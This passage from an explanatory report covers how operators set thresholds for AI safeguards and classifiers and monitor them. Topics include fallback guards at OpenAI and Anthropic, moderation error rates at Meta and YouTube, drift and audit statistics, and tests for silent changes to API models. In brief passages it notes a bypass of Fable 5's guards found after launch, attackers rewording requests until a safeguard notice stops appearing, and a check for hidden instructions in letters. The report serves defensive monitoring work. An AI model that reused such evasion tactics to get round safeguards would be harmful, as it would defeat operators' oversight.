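OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, says that at first only the newest test version of the command-line program displayed a notice of rerouting, so some users had no warning. OpenAI planned to add notices to its other programs within days. It acknowledges that the guards may flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It expects the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but the page doesn't give the number of wrong flags in February or their cause. Users could not have told whether the threshold was too strict, the guards were poor at telling misuse from legitimate work, or the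 software had a fault.

The false positives continued after the launch. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, collected complaints about flags on login code, network software and security tests. One user was flagged in April for routine work on a program's interface. These reports show that errors occurred in ordinary programming, but an error rate can't be calculated from them, because nobody knows how many harmless requests went unflagged or how many wrongly flagged users didn't complain.

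OpenAI also applied some checks to whole accounts, which makes a low error rate per request much more damaging. Suppose a developer sends 4,000 harmless requests a month, and the guard independently flags one in 1,000 by mistake. The developer would get four false flags a month on average. If three flags are enough to reroute the whole account, about 76% of such developers would lose access to the better model each month. In practice, false flags are less evenly spread, because they mostly affect people whose work resembles an attack.

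In February, OpenAI planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on single requests, but some account-level checks remain. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI may temporarily run extra checks on every request from an account with many recent flags, including requests unrelated to security or biology. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* also provides for temporary limits on access to its API, the interface for developers' own software, when suspicious signals reach certain thresholds.

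### Visible and silent fallback

Falling back to a weaker model does less harm to a wrongly flagged user than blocking the request, provided that the user knows about it. If programmers know that a weaker model wrote their code, they can check it more carefully, reword the request or report the false flag. Otherwise, they may conclude that the better model is bad at the task.

Anthropic told Fable 5 users whenever a request about security or biology fell back to Opus 4.8. But for requests about developing advanced AI models, it used a hidden safeguard that let Fable 5 answer but made it less effective. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, the company apologised and made the safeguard visible.

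The argument for not telling users when a safeguard acts is that an attacker who sees a notice can vary a request until the notice no longer appears. Willison, a software developer and blogger, quotes Anthropic's explanation that visible safeguards have to withstand such probing and so take time to get right. Anthropic said it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly and release them quickly with very few false positives, but it now calls using them "the wrong tradeoff".

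A low false-positive rate is also harder to verify when the safeguard is hidden from users. Users can't report a mistake they don't notice, so the operator gets few complaints whether the safeguard is accurate or not. The operator would have to label a random sample of the flagged requests to find out how many were flagged by mistake.

A fallback that is visible in an app can be invisible to a company that builds on the model. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that developers had to request the fallback in every call, and otherwise got a refusal. If a guard blocks a streamed answer before the first word, the stream starts with the answer from Opus 4.8. Later turns in the same conversation may go straight to Opus 4.8 with no marker in the text. Developers can reliably detect a fallback from the usage record at the end of each response,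 which lists every model that took part.

Suppose the insurer chose a confidence threshold using answers from Fable 5, but letters that mention a diagnosis fall back to Opus 4.8. The threshold has never been tested on Opus 4.8's answers, and medical letters are not a random sample of all letters. The insurer should log which model answered and set a separate threshold for the fallback model, or send those letters to clerks until it has enough labels to choose one.

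Both companies now give users more control. For Codex with GPT-5.6, OpenAI shows a message while an extra check runs and offers a retry on a faster, weaker model. For the later models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes labelled answers and a setting that pauses the conversation instead of switching models. The guards also check files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user didn't write can trigger a fallback. After a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back, so one false positive can affect many answers.

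### Meta loosens its rules

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moved in the opposite direction in January 2025. It would keep searching for illegal and severely harmful posts itself, but would rely more on user reports for lesser violations. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of posts a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes.

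Meta then raised the thresholds of its automated systems, requiring more confidence before they removed a post. Raising the threshold loosens a check when the score measures risk. Meta also sometimes required several layers of review. It also switched off systems that made too many mistakes and gave others additional signals to improve their accuracy. By the end of March, Meta estimated that it had halved its mistakes in the United States.

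A company can halve its mistakes by removing fewer posts, without making more accurate decisions. If it removes a million posts and 15% of the removals are wrong, it makes 150,000 mistakes. If it removes half as many at the same error rate, it makes 75,000. Meta did remove less in many policy areas, so some of the drop in its mistakes probably came from acting less often.

A better measure is precision, the share of removals that are correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports worldwide precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026. The December 2024 estimate implies a precision of 80% to 90%, so precision has probably improved somewhat, but that estimate left out large spam attacks and may not be comparable.

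The same mistakes can look rare or common, depending on the total they are compared with. In the third quarter of 2025, about one in ten of Meta's post removals were mistakes, but these affected fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts. With hundreds of billions of posts in a quarter, a rate just under one in 1,000 would still mean more than 100 million wrong removals.

#### More violent content, for several reasons

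Precision doesn't count the harmful posts that stay up. To measure how often people see these, Meta uses a labelled sample to estimate prevalence, the share of content views that are of violating posts. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content changed as follows.

| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
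| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the sample |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to the detection systems |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The last figure is about three times the first. Meta accepts that the looser thresholds contributed to the first rise, but the figures can't show how much, because Meta changed its policies, detection systems and way of measuring within the same year.

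Changes in labelling have a large effect when violations are this rare. Suppose reviewers label 7 in 10,000 sampled views as violating, then label 12 after new training. Measured prevalence rises from 0.07% to 0.12% even though people see the same posts. This 0.05 percentage point rise is as large as the one Meta attributed to world events in 2026.

Other figures have similar problems. The prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a burst of posts in March. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a software bug that more than doubled false positives for a short time in late 2025. Meta also planned to start measuring prevalence with AI tools, a change that introduces another break in the series.

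Meta could have isolated the effect of the thresholds by keeping the old ones for a random share of posts and comparing the two groups over the same weeks. It could have corrected for the change in labelling instructions by having reviewers label the same sample under both the old and the new ones. Comparing the United States with other countries might also have helped, but Meta reported the halving of mistakes only for the United States and precision only for the whole world.

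### YouTube tightens its rules in 2020

Early in the pandemic, many of YouTube's reviewers could not come to work, so the company let software remove more videos without human review and accepted that more of the removals would be wrong. Removals rose from 6.1 million in the first quarter of 2020 to 11.4 million in the second. Appeals about doubled, and the number of videos that YouTube restored after an appeal about quadrupled.

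Removals also nearly doubled, so people appealed about the same share of them as before. But each appeal was about twice as likely to succeed, which suggests that a larger share of the removals were mistakes.

The appeal figures are still indirect evidence. People who appeal are not a random sample of those who lose a video, and many whose videos were wrongly removed may never have appealed. The standard for putting a video back could also have changed. The figures also don't show how much harmful material the extra 5.3 million removals kept from viewers, so they can't establish whether the stricter policy was worthwhile. At Meta, removals fell in 2025, and so did appeals and restored posts. An operator can use appeals as an early warning that a threshold is too strict or too loose, but can't calculate an error rate from them.

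### Users who leave and guards that reassure

Some people who are wrongly blocked stop using the product without appealing or complaining, and this can make a strict guard look better. In the earlier example, 500 of 10,000 sessions were about biology and all of them fell back, a rate of 5%. If the biologists take 300 of those sessions to another supplier, 200 of the remaining 9,700 fall back. The rate drops to 2.1%, although the guard is no more accurate.

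Other users reword their requests. OpenAI suggests trying again with a narrower request, and Anthropic tells users that editing a message often helps after a fallback. This is reasonable advice for honest users, but rewording makes the logs harder to interpret. When a blocked request is followed by a milder one that passes, an operator can't be sure whether the user clarified a harmless request or disguised a harmful one.

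A strict guard can also give its operator false confidence. The guard may be blocking the wrong requests, so a high number of blocks is not evidence of safety. Good test results may also cover only one kind of failure. Before Fable 5's launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal bypass, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. Three days after the launch, a much narrower bypass led to the model being withdrawn from all its users. Likewise, blocking one known technique in over 99% of cases is little evidence that a guard will block the next one.

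Fable 5's guards also reduced privacy for business customers. Anthropic began keeping their requests and the model's answers for 30 days, partly to find attacks and false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, declined to run its verified tests under this rule because it would have had to hand over its secret questions.

### Groups that gain less from a strict threshold

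A strict threshold normally lowers the average error rate among delivered answers, but not equally for all groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested classifiers on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). As the classifiers answered fewer cases, the accuracy gaps between groups often widened, and accuracy fell for some groups.

Their explanation uses the margin m of each case. In a yes/no classifier, m is positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong, and its size is the model's confidence. If the system delivers only answers with a confidence of at least t, the accuracy of the delivered answers is

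P(m ≥ t) / (P(m ≥ t) + P(m ≤ −t))

A stricter threshold removes the uncertain cases in the middle of the score range and keeps the confident ones at both ends. This helps a group if the model's confident answers for that group are mostly right, and hurts it if they are mostly wrong.

Suppose the insurer's model decides whether each letter is a complaint. It has learned to treat anything written on a claim form as a claim, so it often misses complaints that customers write on those forms. For the table, suppose also that the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the insurer sets t at 1.

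| Group of letters | Mean margin | Accuracy if all delivered | Accuracy at the threshold | Coverage at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| Handwritten | 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| Complaints on claim forms | −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Raising the threshold improves accuracy on handwritten letters, but the accuracy gap between them and typed letters grows from 24 to 27 percentage points. People who write by hand also have to wait for a clerk more often. Accuracy on complaints written on claim forms falls, and would fall more if the threshold were raised further. If these complaints are rare, the average accuracy won't show the drop.

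*Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (Shah et al., 2022) found a similar effect in models that predict a number instead of a category. Reducing coverage could make predictions worse for a minority group.

Abstaining did improve accuracy in every group when Jones and colleagues used models trained to be about equally accurate for each group. An operator with a frozen model can't retrain it this way, but the operator can measure accuracy and coverage for each group and set separate thresholds for groups with enough labels. No threshold will work for a group like the complaints on claim forms, so the insurer should send all letters on claim forms to clerks until it has a better model.

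### Which harms an operator can count

None of the four companies could see all the effects of its threshold. Some effects appeared in the logs, some could be found only by carefully labeling a random sample, and others left no trace.

| Operator | In the logs | Needs a labelled sample | Leaves no trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions with a fallback | Share of fallbacks that were mistakes | Biologists who went to another supplier |
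| OpenAI | Rerouted requests and user reports | Wrong reroutings that nobody reported | Developers who blamed the main model for a weak answer |
| Meta | Removals, appeals and restored posts | Precision and prevalence | Posts that people decided not to write |
| YouTube | Removals, appeals and restored videos | Wrong removals that nobody appealed | Videos that people decided not to upload |

Labels are also less certain here than for the insurer's letters. OpenAI gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code, which could come from the code's owner or from somebody planning to attack it. Two careful reviewers may disagree about whether blocking the request was a mistake, because the user's intention isn't in the text. The companies have responded by verifying who is asking. OpenAI gives approved security professionals fewer restrictions, and Anthropic has similar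 programmes for security and the life sciences. This reduces false positives for people who qualify, but a student or hobbyist without institutional backing remains subject to the strict threshold.

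## How can operators tell that the system still works when few answers are checked?

At a threshold of 0.99, the insurer's clerks read 4,000 of each day's 10,000 letters, and nobody reads the other 6,000. If the model began to sort those 6,000 badly, the first sign might be an angry phone call weeks later. The insurer can find out sooner by checking its log, reading a small random sample of the unread letters, and sending the model test letters every day.

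### What to log and which totals to watch

A basic log entry holds the letter, the model version, the score, the threshold, the action and, if anyone later learns it, the correct category. To monitor the system, the insurer should also record:

- the time the letter arrived and the delay at each step;
- the model's instructions and settings;
- the result of every check, including the checks that passed;
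- the raw score as well as the corrected one;
- what a clerk decided, when, and whether the clerk could see the model's category;
- whether the letter was part of a random audit, and what chance it had of selection.

If an insurer keeps only the corrected scores and not the raw ones, it may be unable to fit a new calibration map to old cases. Letters contain personal data, so the insurer may have to delete their text sooner than the numbers.

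Official rules and guidance include similar measures in general terms. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that organisations monitor a system's behaviour in production and plan how to handle user feedback, appeals and overrides. Once the high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act apply, organisations that use a high-risk system must monitor it according to the supplier's instructions and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Sorting post probably doesn't count as high-risk, but pricing life or health insurance for individuals does. Neither text sets an acceptable error rate.

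The insurer can compute several totals every day without any new labels.

| Total | Ordinary value | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Score distribution | 60%, 25% and 15% of letters in the three bands | Different letters, a scanner fault, or a changed model or setting |
| Coverage | 60% | The same causes, or somebody moved the threshold |
| Flag rate of each check | About 1.1% for hidden instructions | An attack, a new kind of harmless text, or an updated guard |
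| Deferred letters whose category a clerk changes | 17% | If it rises, harder letters or a worse model. If it falls, easier letters, or clerks who copy the model |
| Delay | About a second for the model | An overloaded supplier, a different model, or a growing queue of letters |

A single total rarely identifies the cause, so the insurer should also split each total by group. If coverage falls only for letters scanned at one office, the scanner there is the likely cause. If it falls for every kind of letter on the same afternoon and the model also slows down, the supplier has probably changed something.

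### Testing for drift

Drift is a change over time in the inputs or in the scores they receive. A two-sample test compares recent values with those from a reference period. For scores, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max_s |F_reference(s) − F_recent(s)|

F(s) is the share of letters with a score up to s. Suppose 40% of letters scored up to 0.99 on the reference day and 42% do now, and this gap of 0.02 is the largest at any score. With 10,000 letters on each day, chance alone would produce a largest gap above about 0.019 less than 5% of the time, so the drift is statistically significant.

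The change hardly matters, though. If the extra 200 letters moved from the top band, where 2% of answers are wrong, to the middle band, where 10% are wrong, the model makes about 16 more errors a day. All 200 letters now go to clerks anyway. This kind of test shows only that a change is larger than chance would explain, which is true of almost any change when there are enough letters.

A model's accuracy can rise when its data drifts. After a storm, an insurer may receive three times as many letters claiming roof damage. If its model sorts these letters more accurately than others, the model's overall accuracy rises on the same day the drift tests raise alarms. In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2024) warn that operators who treat every shift in the data as a loss of accuracy may pay for retraining they don't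 need.

The insurer can run a similar test on each input field, such as the length of the letter or its language. If it tests 40 fields at the 5% level, it should expect two false alarms a day. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, test the model's confidence instead, because it is a single number whether the inputs are images, text or tables. But this test will miss a change that makes the model wrong without changing its confidence.

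### Looking at the data every day

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it runs on unchanged data. If the insurer tests a new batch of letters every day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

Reusing old data reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. Ackerman and colleagues simulated series of 100 random values whose true mean was always zero. They tested whether the mean was zero after 20 values, after 21, and so on up to 100. In about 23% of the series, at least one of these 81 tests raised a false alarm.

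A sequential test takes the repeated looks into account. Ackerman and colleagues use a change-point model, which works as follows after each new score:

1. Split the series at every possible point into scores before and scores after.
2. Compute a two-sample statistic for each split and keep the largest.
3. Raise an alarm if the largest statistic exceeds a limit h_t, which depends on the number of scores t so far.

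The limits rise over time so that, as long as nothing has changed and no alarm has sounded, each step has the same small chance α of a false alarm. The split with the largest statistic also gives an estimate of when the change began, so the insurer knows which letters to re-examine.

Such a test will still raise a false alarm eventually, on average after 1/α steps. If an insurer receives 10,000 letters a day and runs the test after each one with α set to 1/5,000, it would get about two false alarms a day. It could instead run the test once a day on the daily average and set α to 1/365, which would give about one false alarm a year.

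### Estimating accuracy without labels

Drift tests don't measure accuracy. Several methods try to estimate it from the scores alone. The simplest, average confidence, uses the mean score as the estimate:

estimated accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n) / n

The insurer's raw scores give 97.5%, although the clerks found that only 92% of the letters were sorted correctly. The insurer therefore has to calibrate first, for instance by replacing each score with the accuracy of its band. Suppose the share of letters in the three bands then moves from 60, 25 and 15% to 40, 30 and 30%. The new estimate is

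0.40 × 98.0% + 0.30 × 90.0% + 0.30 × 71.3% = 87.6%

The simplest form of difference of confidences estimates current accuracy by subtracting the fall in mean confidence from the earlier accuracy on labelled cases. The insurer's mean raw score falls by about 1.6 percentage points, so the estimate is 90.4%.

Average thresholded confidence first uses labelled cases to find a threshold score, chosen so that the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate. For the insurer, 8% of labelled letters fall below this threshold, which lies in the lowest band. The estimated accuracy on new letters is the share that score above the threshold. If the lowest band's share of letters doubles and the scores within it keep the same spread, 16% of letters fall below the threshold and the estimated accuracy drops from 92% to 84%.

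| Method | Ordinary day | New mix |
|---|---|---|
| Average of raw scores | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| Difference of confidences, raw scores | 92.0% | 90.4% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 92.0% | 84.0% |
| Average of calibrated scores | 92.0% | 87.6% |
| True accuracy, if each band's accuracy stays the same | 92.0% | 87.6% |

Average thresholded confidence overestimates errors here because it adds 8 errors for every 15 letters that enter the lowest band, where the model gets only about 4 in 15 wrong.

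#### Tests on artificial and real data

Kivimäki and colleagues prove that the average of calibrated scores gives an estimate of accuracy that is right on average, if the scores are still calibrated on the new cases. They also compared the three methods on artificial data, using seven kinds of classifier and batches of 500 cases. They made hard cases more common but kept the relation between inputs and correct answers the same. The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points, after isotonic correction of the scores.

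| Best boundary between the two categories | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Curve | 4.2 | 4.3 | 12.6 |

With the curved boundary, two simple classifiers account for most of the error. Under the largest shift, logistic regression was right on 51.8% of cases, and average confidence differed from that accuracy by 26.8 points. For the other five classifiers, average confidence was never off by more than 1.5 points on average. Across classifiers and shifts, the error of average confidence was strongly correlated with the calibration error, with coefficients of 0.98 and 0.99. Two of the researchers work at NannyML, whose monitoring software uses an estimator of this kind.

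They also derive a margin of error by treating each answer as a coin toss with its own probability of success. For 500 of the insurer's letters on an ordinary day, the margin is about 2.2 percentage points either way, which accounts for chance but not for bad calibration.

A follow-up paper, *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025), used eight real datasets and extended the method to precision, recall and F1. For a guard model with calibrated risk scores, the expected number of real alarms is the sum of the scores of flagged cases, and the expected number of misses is the sum of the scores of passed cases.

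On data like the training data, the accuracy estimates were within half a point of the true accuracy. After the data shifted, they were within 4 points on six datasets and off by 6.2 points on a seventh. On the eighth, ASSISTments, true accuracy fell from 94.2% to 58.6%, and the estimate was off by 31.6 points. The estimate was presumably still near 90%, since calibration error had grown from 0.3% to 32%. An operator without labels would have seen only a small drop when accuracy had fallen by more than a third. These figures are averages over 1,000 batches in which high and low estimates seem to cancel out, so estimates for single batches can be further off.

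Rare misses are even harder to estimate this way. In the earlier example, the check for hidden instructions passes about 9,890 letters a day, one of which contains such instructions, so the average risk score of the passed letters should be about 0.0001. If their average is 0.001 instead, operators will estimate about ten misses a day rather than one, and few calibration sets are large enough to reveal the error.

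#### When accuracy changes within a band

Suppose the insurer's management decides that letters about late payments now count as complaints. Each day, 480 of these letters score above 0.99, and the model still files them as claims. The letters, scores and bands are the same as before, so no drift test on them will raise an alarm, and every estimate in the earlier table stays the same.

But the model now makes 1,280 errors a day instead of 800, so its accuracy is 87.2%, slightly lower than after the change in mix. The top band has 600 errors among 6,000 letters, so the selective risk at a threshold of 0.99 has risen from 2% to 10%. Researchers call this concept shift, meaning that the right answer for a given input has changed. Kivimäki and colleagues accept that no estimator based on confidence works under concept shift, and that an operator without labels can't reliably tell whether it is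 happening.

### Auditing letters that nobody reads

The clerks' corrections won't reveal the problem either, because the clerks read only deferred letters and still correct 680 in 4,000 of them, or 17%, as before. An operator that reviews only flagged or deferred cases can measure how often its alarms are right, but it learns nothing about the bad cases that passed. A detector that misses more bad cases can even appear to improve, because reviewers see fewer of them.

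A random audit of passed cases fills this gap. Suppose clerks check 100 of the 6,000 delivered letters each day, chosen at random, without seeing the model's category. Each audited letter stands for 60 delivered ones, so

total errors = errors among deferred letters + 60 × errors in the audit

On an ordinary day, the clerks find about 2 errors in the audit, so the estimate is 680 + 120 = 800. After the definition of a complaint changes, they find about 10, and the estimate rises to 680 + 600 = 1,280. The audit's 100 daily reviews cost 4 euros each, or 400 euros a day.

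The audit can select some kinds of letters more often than others. For example, the insurer may want to check one in 10 letters about injuries and one in 100 of the rest. Each error found then counts for 10 letters in the first group or 100 in the second, so the log should record each letter's chance of selection. Every delivered letter needs some chance of being selected, including those with the highest scores.

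The insurer can apply a sequential test to the audit as well. To test whether its 2% error rate has doubled, it starts with the number 1. It multiplies the number by 0.04/0.02, or 2, for each wrong letter and by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98, for each right one. If the true rate is 2% or less, the number doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the insurer checks it. If the rate rises to 4%, the number typically reaches 20 after about 400 audited letters, or four days. If the rate rises to 10%, this takes about 60 letters.

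But after months of good results, the number will be close to zero, and a new problem will take a long time to raise it to the alarm level. The insurer can prevent this by never letting the number fall below 1, a method known as CUSUM. False alarms will then occur occasionally, so the insurer should set the alarm level above 20 to keep them rare.

A purely random audit is of little use for finding very rare harms. If one passed letter in 9,890 contains hidden instructions, a random daily audit of 100 passed letters will find one about every 99 days. The insurer can also audit a larger share of the letters with higher risk scores and plant test cases, though planted cases reveal only the kinds of miss that someone has anticipated.

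### Correcting a flag count for the detector's errors

The number of flags is also a poor measure of how common bad cases are. The check for hidden instructions flags 1.089% of letters, but most of those flags are false. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease, and they correct for it with the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

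Sensitivity is the share of bad cases that the detector flags, here 90%, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it passes, here 99%. The result is

(0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001

The true rate is 0.1%, less than a tenth of the flag rate. The formula subtracts the flag rate for harmless letters from the overall flag rate, then divides the result by the difference between the flag rates for bad and harmless letters.

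When bad cases are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity is 99.1%, the same flag rate implies a true rate of 0.21%. If it is 98.9%, the formula gives an impossible, slightly negative rate. To know the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, the insurer would have to label about 38,000 harmless letters. The number of flags can also easily vary by 20 from one day to the next by chance, enough to move a single day's estimate by about 0.2 percentage points.

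The correction is much more dependable when bad cases are common. With the same detector and a flag rate of 9.9%, the true rate is 10%, and an error of 0.1 percentage points in the specificity hardly changes it. Whether bad cases are rare or common, the correction works only if sensitivity and specificity are the same in use as in testing. Sensitivity is harder to keep up to date, because an operator can measure it only by finding bad cases that the detector missed.

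### Repairing and auditing a score with few labels

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) proposes a way to correct confidence scores for new cases with few new labels. It starts from the fact that a calibrated score can hide predictable errors. For example, if every answer has a confidence of 0.8 and 80% are right, the wrong 20% may all confuse minutes with hours.

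The repair, one of the method's three parts, uses a probe trained on old labelled cases to predict whether an answer is right. The probe is run on new cases without labels, and isotonic regression then fits the old score to the probe's predictions. The probe can be wrong about individual answers as long as its errors cancel out at each level of the score. In six tests with two small language models, each with 500 labelled old questions and 500 unlabelled new ones, the repair lowered the average squared error by 4.9 to 16.4% compared with a correction fitted only to the old labels. In other tests it brought no clear gain or made the score worse.

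The operator therefore needs some labels from the new cases to decide whether to adopt the repair. Dey and colleagues use a betting test that resembles the running number in the insurer's audit. For each labelled question, D is the new score's squared error minus the old score's. A starting capital of 1 is multiplied by

1 − stake × D / B

where B is the largest difference possible. If the new score is no better than the old one, the capital doesn't grow on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of ending at 20 or more. The full test averages over five stakes and raises the bar when there are several new scores to choose from. In 47,400 replays with real scores, it adopted an improvement 43% of the time, compared with 15% for an older test with the same error limit. In constructed cases, it needed between a quarter and half as many labelled questions.

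The last part tests for errors that remain after the repair. It checks whether the gap between outcome and score, which should average zero, is systematically positive or negative for some kind of question. For the insurer, a score of 0.9 might be right on average but too high for travel claims and too low for motor claims. The test can find such a pattern only in features the operator supplies. When the model gives several answers to one question, the test counts them as one observation, because they often share a mistake. Finding no pattern doesn't prove that the remaining errors are small.

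### Silent changes to a model behind an API

A drop in coverage on Tuesday could mean that Tuesday's letters were unusual or that the supplier changed the model on Monday night. To tell which, the insurer can send the model the same set of labelled letters every day. Because these letters never change, a lasting change in the answers must come from the model, its settings or the supplier's machines.

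Hosted models often give slightly different answers to identical requests, so the insurer first needs to know how much its results vary when nothing has changed. Suppose it tests the same 200 letters each day, and normally one or two get a different category from the day before. One morning 18 do, with 15 going from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right. If the changes were as likely to help as to harm, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so accuracy has almost certainly fallen. If the insurer had used a different sample of 200 letters each day, the same fall, from 92% to 86%, would just miss statistical significance at the usual 5% level, because the samples themselves would also vary.

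*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more sensitive test that needs no labels. The test sends the single letter "x" and requests one token with its log-probabilities. It averages the log-probability of each candidate token over many requests, repeats this in a later period, and takes the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. To check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, it shuffles the requests between the periods many times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large. The test detected some changes as small as a single step of further training. Running it hourly would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

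Researchers tracked 189 model services from 10 suppliers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. Nearly all affected models with published weights, and none affected the 19 OpenAI services. They asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of the latter said it makes changes regularly. The count is therefore unconfirmed. At least one change seems to have been superficial, because only the text of the tokens changed and the probabilities stayed the same.

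*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a later paper by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), uses only the text of the answer, because leading commercial models seldom return log-probabilities. It relies on prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely output. Even at a sampling temperature of zero, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, after which the same token appears every time.

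The tester sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those whose answers differ between repeats. It then samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference, and later sends each one three times per check. The tester measures change by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between old and new token frequencies. If a prompt used to produce two tokens equally often and now always produces one of them, the distance is 0.5.

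Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched the public changelog of a supplier, Together AI, which on 29 January had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Hourly checks would have cost about $0.52 per service per year. In a larger set of 131 inexpensive services, 78% had at least one usable prompt. The method failed for two services that hide the model's reasoning, because the tester never sees the first token. It could fail for many of the most capable models for the same reason, and the insurer would have to rely on its fixed letters for those.

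These tests can miss faults that affect only some requests. Chauvin and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of infrastructure bugs in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers and went unnoticed for weeks. At the worst point, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, so about five in six test prompts would have received normal answers. The tests can also be too sensitive, since a change that breaks a tie between two tokens may not affect how the model sorts letters. The insurer could run one of these tests every hour, and run the 200 labelled letters once a day and after any alarm.

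### When to recalibrate

An alarm is a reason to investigate, and the right response depends on which measurements changed.

| Fixed letters | Daily scores | Errors in the audit | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | Any | New model or settings | Label a new sample, recalibrate and choose the threshold again |
| Same | Changed | Within the limit | Different mix of letters | Keep the threshold and check the clerks' workload |
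| Same | Changed | Above the limit | Letters that the model finds harder | Label recent letters and choose the threshold again |
| Same | Same | Above the limit | New definition or a new confident mistake | Find out which letters are affected |

In the last case, recalibration can make things worse. After the definition of a complaint changes, accuracy in the top band is 90%, below the break-even of 93.3%, so a recalibrated system would defer every letter. That would cost 40,000 euros a day in reviews. Sending only the 480 letters about late payments to clerks would cost 1,920 euros, and new instructions to the model might fix the problem for less.

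While it waits for new labels, the insurer can use a stricter threshold or, if the supplier still offers it, go back to the previous version of the model. It should also choose the threshold again after every recalibration, even a small one. In one of the tests by Dey and colleagues, a correction lowered a model's highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516. The threshold was still 0.90, so the share of answers the system accepted fell from 73% to zero.
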